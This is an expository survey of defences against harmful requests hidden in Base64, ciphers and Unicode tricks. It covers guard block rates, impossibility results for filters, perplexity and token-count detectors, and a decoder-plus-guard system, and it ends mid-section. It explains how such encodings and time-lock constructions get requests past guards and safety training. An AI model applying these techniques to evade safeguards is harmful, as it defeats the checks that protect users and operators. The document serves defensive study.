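# Defending language models against encoded harmful requests: general and tailored defences

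## Encoded requests and the places where a defence can act

Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. Many also add a guard, a separate classifier that reads a request or a reply and allows or blocks it. Some users try to get past both safeguards by rewriting a request in Base64, a cipher or another encoding that the model can read but the safeguards may not recognise. A defender can build a separate countermeasure for each known encoding or look for one defence that works for any encoding. Blocking everything that looks encoded would also block legitimate requests, because programmers routinely paste Base64 and hexadecimal text into these systems.

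### Encodings and their families

An encoding is a rule f that rewrites a text in such a way that an inverse rule f⁻¹ recovers the original. For any text x,

f⁻¹(f(x)) = x.

The text before encoding is the plaintext. Base64, a standard way of sending files through channels built for text, writes each group of three bytes as four characters from a 64-character alphabet. It turns "Hello" into "SGVsbG8=", where the equals sign pads the second group because "Hello" has only five bytes. ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning "Hello" into "Uryyb". Applying it again restores the word because the alphabet has twenty-six letters. Neither encoding uses a secret key, so anyone who recognises it can undo it. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) uses the same definition but tolerates small losses when text is encoded and decoded, such as a change of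 capitals, as long as the content survives.

Encodings can also be stacked. If f₁ is ROT13 and f₂ is Base64, the composition g(x) = f₂(f₁(x)) turns "Hello" into "Uryyb" and then into "VXJ5eWI=". Decoding must undo the last layer first, so g⁻¹(y) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(y)). The order of encoding matters, since Base64 followed by ROT13 gives "FTIfoT8=" instead. If a tool removes only the Base64 layer from "VXJ5eWI=", the guard receives "Uryyb", which is no more useful to it than the fully encoded string.

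In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 19 encodings on two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They checked in code that all 19 are exactly invertible. They then encoded 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, added a line naming the encoding, and counted how many each guard blocked.

| Family | Encoding | Harmless example | Llama Guard 3 blocked | WildGuard blocked |
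|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte encodings and ciphers | Base64, Base32, hexadecimal, binary, decimal character codes, Unicode escapes, ROT13, two Caesar shifts, Atbash, Vigenère, Morse | Hello → Khoor (Caesar shift of 3) | 0 to 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Reordering | Characters reversed | Hello → olleH | 0 | 0 |
| Reordering | Words reversed | good morning all → all morning good | 65 | 73 |
| Surface changes | Look-alike letters (homoglyphs) | Hеllо, with a Cyrillic е and о | 92 | 75 |
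| Surface changes | Invisible zero-width characters between letters | looks like Hello | 83 | 71 |
| Surface changes | Full-width letters | Ｈｅｌｌｏ | 85 | 0 |
| Surface changes | Combining marks | H́éĺĺó | 79 | 25 |
| Surface changes | Invisible Unicode "tag" characters | looks empty | 0 | 0 |

The guards blocked almost none of the requests written in the twelve byte encodings and ciphers. Reversing the order of the words leaves each word intact, so Zhang and colleagues treat that row as a control. Surface changes, except for tag characters, keep the text legible to a person, and the guards caught many of them. But an encoding's family only roughly predicts how a guard will behave. On the same 100 full-width requests, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.

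Researchers often group translation, program code and text inside images with encodings such as Base64, although the first three are not exactly invertible. A sentence translated into German and back may end up with different words. *Blind, Not Weak*, a 2026 study of models that read both text and images, mixes Base64 with symbolic logic, classical language, code and pictures. An auxiliary language model writes five of its transformations and can drop or distort part of the request. One way to check that the content survived is to ask the target model (the one that answers the request and that the defence protects) to restate the original.

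Grouping these encodings makes sense because in each case the target model understands a form that the safeguards handle badly. The remedies differ, though. A short program can decode Base64 exactly, but recovering a request from a picture or a page of set theory takes text recognition or another language model, and the result is at best a close paraphrase.

### Why a model may answer in code what it refuses in plain words

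*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the standard explanation, which it called mismatched generalisation. A language model first learns from a huge and varied body of text, and it picks up Base64 because the internet contains a lot of it. Safety training comes later and uses a much smaller and more conventional set of examples. The model therefore learns to read kinds of text that its safety training doesn't cover. When a harmful request arrives in one of these forms, the model can still follow the instructions but may not refuse.

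Wei and colleagues' clearest evidence came from comparing two OpenAI models of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64, and the researchers classified 91 per cent of its outcomes on the Base64 test as "unclear". GPT-4 could follow them, but its safeguards were weaker in Base64 than in plain English, so its greater capability had introduced a vulnerability. The researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so they inferred the cause from the models' behaviour.

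Later work supports this account. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports evidence for mismatched generalisation, which it attributes to overfitting to the patterns covered in safety training.

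Wei and colleagues concluded from this that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, a requirement they called safety-capability parity. A guard that cannot read Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it. The guards in the table are small models built on general-purpose models that decode poorly. When Zhang and colleagues asked those base models to write out the plaintext, Llama-3.1-8B recovered nothing under 12 of the 19 encodings and Mistral-7B nothing under 14. Poor decoding probably does not fully explain the guards' failures, since their internal activations sometimes carried harmful content that the guards then passed as safe.

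### One request through a deployed system

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write a deployed system as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P))).

The inner filter reads the prompt P, the language model answers it, and the outer filter reads the answer. Each filter either passes the text on or replaces it with a refusal. An attack has to get through both filters and also draw a harmful answer from the model, which is harder than fooling the model alone. The formula leaves out several places where an operator can intervene. We can find them by tracing what happens when a user pastes in "V2hhdCB0aW1lIGlzIGl0Pw==", which is Base64 for "What time is it?".

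Before the guard reads anything, a program can spot the Base64, decode it and pass along the plain question. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 security contest in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had to protect a secret behind system instructions and two filters. It then recommends that operators decode characters written as numbers, rejoin split words and standardise code-like formatting before filtering. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds text extracted from images to this list. It also recommends that filters take earlier turns in the conversation into account, because a user can spread a request over several messages.

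The next place a defence can act is the guard. Its builder can include encoded examples in its training data or base it on a model strong enough to decode requests itself. A stronger guard costs more to run on every message, so companies now arrange guards in stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI runs a fast classifier over all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models to pick out biological topics, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the user may see the response.

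If the guard lets the string through, the target model's own training is the next safeguard. The model may decode the question, recognise that it is harmful and decline. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. Mismatched generalisation means that such training may not extend to requests in Base64.

While the target model works on the string, each layer of the network passes internal numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe, a small classifier trained on these activations, can look for harmful content in them. Probes are attractive for encoded text because the target model has to do some decoding in order to answer, so its activations may hold content that an outside guard could not extract. Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini to catch misuse for cyberattacks. Probes require access to the model's internals,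 and *Exstill* points out that a company that builds its product on another provider's model cannot read that model's activations.

A guard can also check the reply, which may well be in plain English even when the request was not. But users can ask for an encoded reply too, and some disguised replies make sense only when read with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a guard for Anthropic's models that reads the reply alongside the request, batch by batch, as the target model generates it.

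The last point at which a defence can act is after an attack has succeeded. Operators search stored conversations for misuse they missed and invite outsiders to report new methods. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards on its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 and runs a programme for security researchers to submit their findings. A confirmed report can lead to a new decoder or to more training data for the guard or the target model.

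Cunningham and colleagues connect these layers in their final system. A probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Because a flag from the first stage only triggers a second check, that stage can raise many false alarms without refusing any requests. But if the first stage, which uses little compute, misses an encoded request, the better classifier in the second stage never checks it.

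### General and tailored defences, and how to measure them

A tailored defence handles one encoding or a fixed list of them, while a general defence aims to handle encodings that nobody has listed in advance. Most real defences fall between the two. A Base64 decoder in front of the guard is at the tailored end because it handles only one encoding. A guard that reads only replies is near the general end, provided the replies are in plain language, because it doesn't depend on how the user wrote the request. A target model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in ten encodings might also refuse them in an eleventh, but the design alone doesn't show whether it will.

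Huang framed the choice between general and tailored defences as an empirical question about whether all encodings exploit the same weakness. If they do, a single defence could repair it, but if each exploits a different weakness, the defender may need a separate defence for every encoding.

Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play. When Wei and colleagues tested the model in 2023, every role-play attack failed, but other kinds of attack still worked. The model also refused a harmless question posed in the same role-play setting, so this narrow training worked partly by making the model reject the setting itself.

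The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For a set D of harmful requests,

ASR = (number of requests in D whose reply a judge rates unsafe) / |D|,

where the judge is usually another language model. A low rate does not always speak well of the defence. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from Base64 largely because it could not read it. The ensemble attack success rate counts a request as soon as at least one attack in a set succeeds on it. If each of two encodings gets ten harmful answers out of a hundred, the ensemble rate lies between 10 and 20 per cent, depending on how far the two lists of requests overlap. This is the more relevant figure for a defender whose opponent can try again.

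The basic measure of a guard is its block rate, the share of requests it stops. When one guard sits before the target model and another after it, their combined block rate is not the sum of the two rates. If the first would catch 60 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second 50, between 0 and 40 could slip past both, depending on how many exchanges both would catch. Xin and colleagues therefore report a separate pass rate for exchanges that neither guard catches.

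The drawback of these defences for ordinary users is over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first guard system of this type, found that the system added refusals in 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the figure to 0.05 per cent for the system's successor. Companies sometimes deliberately accept much more over-refusal. For example, Anthropic set the guards on Claude Fable 5 to block many harmless biology questions, which then went to a less capable model.

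Low over-refusal on everyday traffic is weak evidence that a defence will accept harmless encoded text, since most conversations contain no encoded text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, argue that every test of encoded harmful requests needs a matched set of harmless ones in the same encoding. They report the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on the matched harmless ones. The same subtraction can be applied to a guard's block rates. Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 of 100 harmful requests written in look-alike letters, but *Unread or Unenforced?* reports that it also blocked 39 of 100 harmless requests written the same way, compared with 23 in plaintext.

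These figures show whether a defence is general only if the test includes held-out encodings, which the builder used in neither design nor training. Holding out a whole family of encodings is a harder and more informative test than holding out one variant. If a guard is trained on a Caesar shift of three and tested on a shift of seven, the two encodings are so similar that success would be little evidence that it can handle Morse code or invisible characters. The test requests should also be new, because a classifier can recognise a request from its training data even in an encoding it was not trained on.

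## Why no list of encodings is complete and what limits a general defence

A defender who wants a countermeasure for every encoding soon runs into large numbers. In a letter substitution, a fixed table replaces each letter with another, and ROT13 and Atbash are two such tables. The table can send A to any of 26 letters, B to any of the remaining 25, and so on, which makes

26! = 26 × 25 × … × 1 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶

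tables in all. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 13 billion years.

Stacking encodings multiplies the possibilities further. Huang compiled 20 basic transformations, and applying three different ones in a row gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences. Adding a twenty-first transformation would raise that total by 1,140. Some sequences are unusable because, for example, Base64 has to come after any step that works on whole words. Some also produce the same result, as when a Caesar shift of three and ROT13, applied in either order, move each letter sixteen places. Huang still counted thousands of valid sequences of two or three steps.

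Decoding takes less work than these counts suggest. Codebreakers can usually work out a substitution table from a few sentences of text, without trying all 26! tables, because the most common letters of English become the most common symbols. A program that removes one layer at a time needs 20 decoders rather than 6,840, provided it can recognise each layer. But no list can cover rules that belong to no known family, and people can always invent more of them.

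A good reply to the counting argument is that a model cannot act on a message it cannot decode, so only the encodings the target model can read matter. For a weak model, these may be few enough to list. But the set grows with the model's ability, as the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on ciphers illustrates, so a list that was complete for one model may be incomplete for its successor. Tools also enlarge the set. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a model with a code interpreter can carry out transformations it would get wrong unaided. The set also has no sharp boundary, since a model may decode a short message correctly and garble a long one.

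### What a general defence has to do

Let V(x) be the verdict, block or allow, that a defence gives on a text x, and let R be the set of encodings that the target model can read. A general defence must satisfy

V(f(x)) = V(x) for every text x and every encoding f in R.

A tailored defence has to meet the same demand, but only for the encodings on a finite list L. If L contains everything in R, the tailored defence is also general for that model until the operator replaces the model or gives it a new tool.

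The equation requires a defence to give the same verdict on a request in plaintext and in encoded form, but it does not require that verdict to be correct. A defence that blocks everything satisfies it. The verdicts on plaintext therefore have to be good, because any mistakes there carry over. Llama Guard 3, which blocked 23 of 100 harmless plaintext requests, would have to block the same 23 in Base64. Blocking a harmless request because it is in Base64 violates the equation as much as letting a harmful one through for the same reason. No real defence will satisfy the equation for every text, and a defender can only estimate how often it holds by testing on held-out encodings.

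The equation gives one precise reason for safety-capability parity, the requirement that a defence be able to decode whatever the target model can decode. Suppose the model can decode some encoding f but the guard cannot, so the guard cannot distinguish an encoded bomb-making request from an encoded cake recipe. It must then give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Its harm gap is zero whether it blocks everything in that encoding or nothing.

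A guard can sometimes achieve a harm gap above zero without understanding the prompts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the harmful and harmless prompts in their test set differed in length, and that the difference survived encoding. They therefore calculated the largest harm gap that a rule based on length alone could achieve and compared the guards' results with it. An attacker can pad or shorten a request, so a defender cannot rely on such cues.

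Decoding a harmful request is necessary for recognising it but does not guarantee that a guard will block it. The two guards that Zhang and colleagues tested passed some requests even though the harmful content was present in the guards' activations. On text with zero-width characters, this happened for 8 of 100 requests with one guard and 7 of 100 with the other. The researchers did not test whether the guards could have used that content to reach their verdicts. If they could, more training on verdicts might help, but it would not help a guard that never recovered the content. A decoder placed in front of the guard works just as well as decoding inside it, for any encoding that the decoder knows.

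### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. They offer two proofs, one about programs and one about encodings.

The proof about programs assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every program that does something forbidden when it runs and passes all the others. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its outside effects switched off and then, if P stops, does something forbidden. The new program is forbidden exactly when P stops. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the conclusion to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

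Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. The theorem also has little bearing on Base64 or ciphers. Decoding Base64 always finishes quickly. The theorem makes it hard to predict a program's behaviour, and this is equally hard when the program arrives unencoded.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that could produce any finite string, a perfect output filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs. If outputs have a maximum length, however, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so a complete table of them would in principle be a perfect filter. Nobody has a general method for writing such tables when the underlying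 policy is undecidable.

A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, and any tolerance δ, some filter blocks every forbidden output and blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. Such a filter uses a finite list of strings that together account for more than 1 − δ of the probability. It passes the permitted strings on that list and blocks everything else. The proof establishes that this filter exists, but it provides no general way to determine which strings are permitted.

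A low average error rate is less reassuring when an adversary chooses the text. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, a filter can miss every attack and still have a miss rate of only 0.01 per cent over all traffic.

Glukhov and colleagues' proof about encodings covers texts of limited length. It assumes that if a reply is forbidden, any encoding of it that the recipient can undo is also forbidden. This invariance principle is close to the equation for a general defence, applied to replies. The proof also assumes that the target model can encode its own answer with any invertible rule that a user specifies.

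A toy policy makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a filter must forbid the word "green" and permit the word "terra". ROT13 turns "green" into "terra". A filter that sees only the reply "terra" cannot know whether the user wanted the Latin for "earth" or the forbidden word in ROT13. ROT13 links these two words by coincidence, but for any two strings x and y there is some invertible rule that swaps them and leaves every other string alone. If x is forbidden and y is permitted, y could be an encoding of x, so invariance requires the filter to forbid y too. In the notation above,

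V(y) = V(f(x)) = V(x),

and since this holds for every pair, the filter must either permit everything or forbid everything.

The proof is sound, but it assumes a very capable model and user. Most invertible rules have no short description. A rule that turned a page of forbidden instructions into a page of gardening advice would generally have to contain the instructions, and a user who could write it down would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real users seldom know the forbidden answer in advance. Such users would have to choose a rule that works on any text, such as encryption. The output of ordinary encryption looks like noise, which a filter can reject.

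The proof also assumes that a text must be forbidden if it could possibly have a hidden meaning. A sensible filter would weigh probabilities, and the chance that "terra" in an essay on Roman farming is ROT13 is close to zero. The all-or-nothing result doesn't apply to requests if the target model reads only a modest set of encodings, because few ordinary sentences are also meaningful messages in Base64 or Morse code.

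Glukhov and colleagues also note that their result about encodings covers only replies. It does not apply to a filter that examines the request and the reply together, since the request may reveal the encoding rule. They also exclude methods that use the model's internal activations, though they doubt that such methods could offer guarantees.

### Filters weaker than the model they protect

A filter that runs on every message must use little computing power, usually much less than the target model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that difference alone is enough to make the filter fail. In the paper's setting, the filter's builder can send the model test prompts but cannot look inside it. The filter must also pass nearly all the prompts from an "innocent prompt generator", a program that writes varied and harmless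 requests, because otherwise a filter could succeed by blocking everything.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that anyone can make quickly but can solve only by doing a set amount of work. The classic version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring the number r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The maker knows that n is the product of two primes p and q, and can use this to replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, because 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Someone who knows only that n = 77 has to square ten times to reach the same 16. These numbers are small enough to factor at a glance, but with very large primes nobody has found a way to skip the squarings, even with many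 computers working in parallel. That no shortcut exists is an assumption, though one that cryptographers have relied on for decades.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. A sender encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key.
2. The sender converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle.
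3. A text generator makes random choices as it writes. The sender uses the string of bits to settle those choices for the innocent generator, which then produces an ordinary-looking prompt.
4. A specially constructed target model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

To tell this prompt from an innocent one, a filter would have to tell the puzzle from random bits, which the cryptographic assumption rules out for any filter that is too fast. The target model takes time roughly proportional to t for each token (a word or part of a word), and the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model spent 10¹² steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million steps. It may therefore not cover a guard with a tenth of the target model's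 computing power.

The more serious limit is the target model in step 4, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues concede may look contrived. They prove that there are models that no fast outside filter can protect, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them. The result matters most to a regulator or customer who has to filter a model that somebody else built and cannot rule out hidden behaviour. A company that trained its own model has more information for ruling it out. Ball and colleagues also have versions of the theorem in which no filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient computation, can protect the model. But in these versions the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key with a matching secret one.

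Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the findings as applying to any present or future filter-based system, a broader claim than Ball and colleagues proved. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to unmodified commercial models and found that even guards that could reason could not detect such requests reliably without prohibitive extra computation.

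The theorem does not explain why guards fail on Base64. A time-lock puzzle is designed to be slow to solve, but a few lines of code can decode Base64 almost instantly. Guards that miss Base64 have enough time to decode it but lack the ability, which a defender can easily add. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on filtering requests in commonly used encodings.

### Ways round the limits and what they cost

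One answer to Ball and colleagues is to use a guard as capable as the target model. They object that such a guard would itself need aligning, and that an operator who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection is weaker when the operator trusts the model's maker and worries only about the model's users. A guard only has to return a verdict, which is a narrower job than an assistant's, and adding one means an attacker has to get past two systems. But if the guard is a copy of the target model, both may well fail on the same requests.

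A guard that reasons about each request for as long as the target model does could nearly double the computing bill, and it delays every answer. Running guards in stages saves money, and so does refusing any message that the strong guard cannot decode within a fixed computing limit. Both measures work for visibly encoded text, though the second also turns away harmless users who paste in text that is hard to decode. Neither helps against Ball and colleagues' construction, where the prompt looks like ordinary text that needs no decoding.

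If the target model checks requests itself, the checker can decode anything the model can. Ball and colleagues favour this direction, and concluded that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. However, their theorem concerns outside filters and does not guarantee that a check inside the model will work. In mismatched generalisation, for example, a model understands an encoded request and answers it anyway. A self-check also creates a single point of failure, since a prompt that misleads the model may mislead its check too. Training the model to be more careful in one respect can also make it worse in another.

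Self-checking is also hard for outsiders to verify. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of their paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have access to a model's weights and that developers must invest at least as many resources in safety as in capability. The theorem partly supports the second recommendation but does not entail it, because it compares the running times of a filter and a model, not research budgets.

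A defender can also reduce the problem by restricting what the system accepts. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant that accepts only approved templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with certain people on a certain date. A classifier matches each message to a template, and the developer checks every template in advance. An encoded request matches no template, so the system never acts on it. This restriction removes most of what makes a language model useful. Glukhov and colleagues observe that if the inputs come from a fixed list and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a lookup table could replace the model. The blanks in a template can still hold free text, and if another model reads that text, encoded requests become a problem again.

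A milder restriction would accept only text that looks like ordinary language. It would stop Base64 and most ciphers, but it would also reject programmers' code and might reject languages that the filter handles badly. It would not stop a message that Ball and colleagues' method disguises as an ordinary prompt. Amer and colleagues add that refusing too much is not always safe, since a blocked answer may have contained a warning or a remedy that someone needed.

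A filter on plain-language replies does not have to decode the request, but Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem on the limits of reply filters, including those that run for longer than the model. The theorem depends on a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access, and that may take far more computation than either has available. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. They acknowledge that a reply filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A plain-English recipe for a known poison is much nearer to that case than the business plan is, so the theorem is a weak objection to screening replies for such recipes. The main drawbacks of reply filters are that the target model has to generate a reply before the filter can judge it, and that the filter must either decode encoded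 replies or block them, including Base64 that a programmer asked for.

Some systems can run commands or send messages as well as write text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided that it observes every action before it happens and can stop it. The monitor does not need to decode anything, because a command to delete a database is the same whether the user asked for it in English or in Morse code. The guarantee does not cover cases where the text itself is harmful, because the monitor would then have to interpret the text.

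## Spotting encoded text and undoing known encodings before the check

A short program can decode Base64 for a guard that cannot, but it must first detect that the text is encoded. Some detectors do this by measuring how far the text departs from ordinary language, without decoding it. They can catch unlisted encodings but cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A decoder recovers the request so that the guard can check its content, but it works only for encodings its builder anticipated.

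### Detectors that do not read the text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where Pr is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. A perplexity filter flags any text above a chosen threshold.

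Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to catch the strings of gibberish that some attackers append to a request. These strings had extremely high perplexity, but so did many harmless prompts, so they had to add the length of the text as a second signal.

Short sentences are especially hard to judge by perplexity, because the model has little context to predict from. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137, and "This film is goodd" about 1,045, according to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter with a threshold of 106, which was supposed to keep false alarms within 1 per cent. Even the correctly spelled sentence exceeds that threshold under GPT-2. The filter flagged 26.75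 per cent of 2,000 harmless English prompts and 28.67 per cent of harmful prompts in ten kinds of disguise, so it hardly distinguished the two groups.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, replaced the language model with a simple count. Before a model reads a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The usual kind builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur most often in a large collection of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while unusual strings stay in small pieces. The filter computes

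CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags a text whose average number of characters per token falls below a threshold.

The worked example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits it into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three, the same 613 characters become 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92 characters per token, so it passes the original and flags the shifted version.

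Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar shift of three, reversed characters and leetspeak, which turns "Hello" into "H3110". The best thresholds for four popular tokenisers lay between 2.69 and 2.92, and accuracy on the individual encodings ranged from 99.1 to 99.8 per cent. They chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. This probably inflated the results very little, because they fitted only one number to roughly 120,000 texts. They did not test the thresholds on encodings left out of the fitting, although one threshold worked for five rather different encodings.

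Zychlinski and Kainan give no overall false-alarm rate, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6 per cent on four of the five encodings. Each comparison used the same plain prompts, so the simplest explanation for the matching scores is that nearly all the errors were plain prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. Plain prompts made up half of each comparison, so an overall error of 0.4 per cent would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8 per cent of them. At that rate, a service that received a million such prompts a day would wrongly flag about 8,000.

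Counting tokens takes almost no extra computation, because the target model has to tokenise the text anyway, whereas a perplexity filter has to run a language model. Perplexity also failed to separate plain from encoded prompts cleanly in Zychlinski and Kainan's comparison. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict. After a few groups of binary digits, a model can predict with fair confidence that the next symbol will be a zero, a one or a space.

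The token filter works on texts as short as about three tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan look for encoded fragments in otherwise normal messages by sliding a five-token window along the text and testing each position. Running many tests per message makes it more likely that an unusual surname or an order number will be wrongly flagged.

Both filters miss encodings that produce fluent text. For example, reversing the word order barely changes the number of characters per token. A code in which ordinary words stand for other words can also defeat the perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports an audit of a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluently worded attacks. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the attacks succeeded.

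The filters also flag harmless text that was rare in the data used to train the tokeniser or the language model. They flag a programmer's harmless Base64 along with Base64 that hides a harmful request. Yang and colleagues attribute the high perplexity of Zulu text to its distance from natural English, so a harmless question in Zulu would have high perplexity too.

Chinese and Arabic caused so many errors that Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, to recognise them. GPT-2's tokeniser needs six tokens for the three characters of 你好吗 ("How are you?"). Decoding those tokens one at a time produces at least six characters, compared with three in the original. For text in Latin letters, the decoded and original character counts are equal, so their ratio can be used to decide which texts to exempt from the threshold. The defence still doesn't cover encoded Chinese and Arabic. The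 exemption doesn't help languages such as Zulu that use the Latin alphabet, and the main tests used only English prompts.

### Blocking flagged text or checking it more strictly

Blocking every prompt that a format detector flags will also block programmers' harmless Base64. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) suggested passing prompts flagged by a perplexity filter to other defences instead of rejecting them.

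Running a stricter check only on flagged messages can add fairly little compute. Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of messages and the stricter check uses twenty times as much compute as the ordinary guard. The extra checks then add 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, or 20 per cent, to the average compute spent screening a message. Harmless users whose messages are flagged wait a little longer, but nobody is refused merely for using Base64.

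*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) deals with messages hidden in text that language models write, and it treats text according to the type of warning. Text with suspicious Unicode characters goes to a cleaning program, other flagged text goes to a model that rewrites it, and everything else passes unchanged. The evaluation first applies every treatment to every text, then runs again with treatment only for the texts the detector selects. Comparing the two results shows whether a hidden message survived because the treatment failed or because the detector never triggered it. A defender should make the same comparison for encoded requests, since a text that the first detector passes never reaches the second check, however strict that check is.

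The stricter check also has to be able to read the encoding. Otherwise it can only guess from the format, as the detector did.

### A tailored decoder, step by step

DecipherGuard, which Yang and colleagues developed with the toll-road company Transurban, is a guard with a decoder in front of it. It handles Base64, Caesar shifts and translation into Zulu. If a user sends "Zkdw wlph lv lw?", the decoder reverses the Caesar shift of three, and the guard checks the decoded text, "What time is it?"

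1. A standard program tries to decode the message as Base64 and interpret the result as text. The attempt fails here. Had it succeeded, the decoder would have passed on the result and stopped.
2. A language detector that knows 75 languages examines the message. If it recognises Zulu, the decoder sends the text to Google's translation service and passes on the English. It does not recognise Zulu here.
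3. The decoder tries every Caesar shift and runs the language detector on each result. Moving the letters another 23 places completes a full turn of the alphabet and produces "What time is it?", which the detector should identify as English.
4. A fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 3 reads the recovered question and classifies it as safe or unsafe.

The published pseudocode stops at the first shift that the detector classifies as English, but in the accompanying text the decoder picks the most English-like of all 26 versions. The second rule is safer for short messages, where a wrong shift can easily produce an English word. Neither description makes an exception for other languages, so a harmless question in French fails the Zulu test and goes on to the Caesar step, which could turn it into nonsense. Skipping that step whenever the detector already recognises a natural language would be a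 simple fix.

To test the system, Yang and colleagues took 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections and disguised each in ten ways, producing 18,790 attack prompts. Three of the disguises were Base64 encoding, the Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu, and the other seven embedded the request in a template, such as role play, or in program code. They used 10 per cent of the attack prompts for fine-tuning, 10 per cent for validation and 80 per cent for testing, and added 2,000 harmless prompts to measure false alarms. Their "defence success rate" is the share of attack prompts the system blocked.

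| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 alone | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar shift | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Base64 shows the largest gain. Its decoding is exact, whereas the Caesar step depends on a language detector and the Zulu step on machine translation. The translation step also sends users' messages to an outside company, which undermines the goal of keeping data in-house. Yang and colleagues recommend a local translation model for real use. They did not measure the delay the decoder adds.

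### What the fine-tuning may have taught the guard

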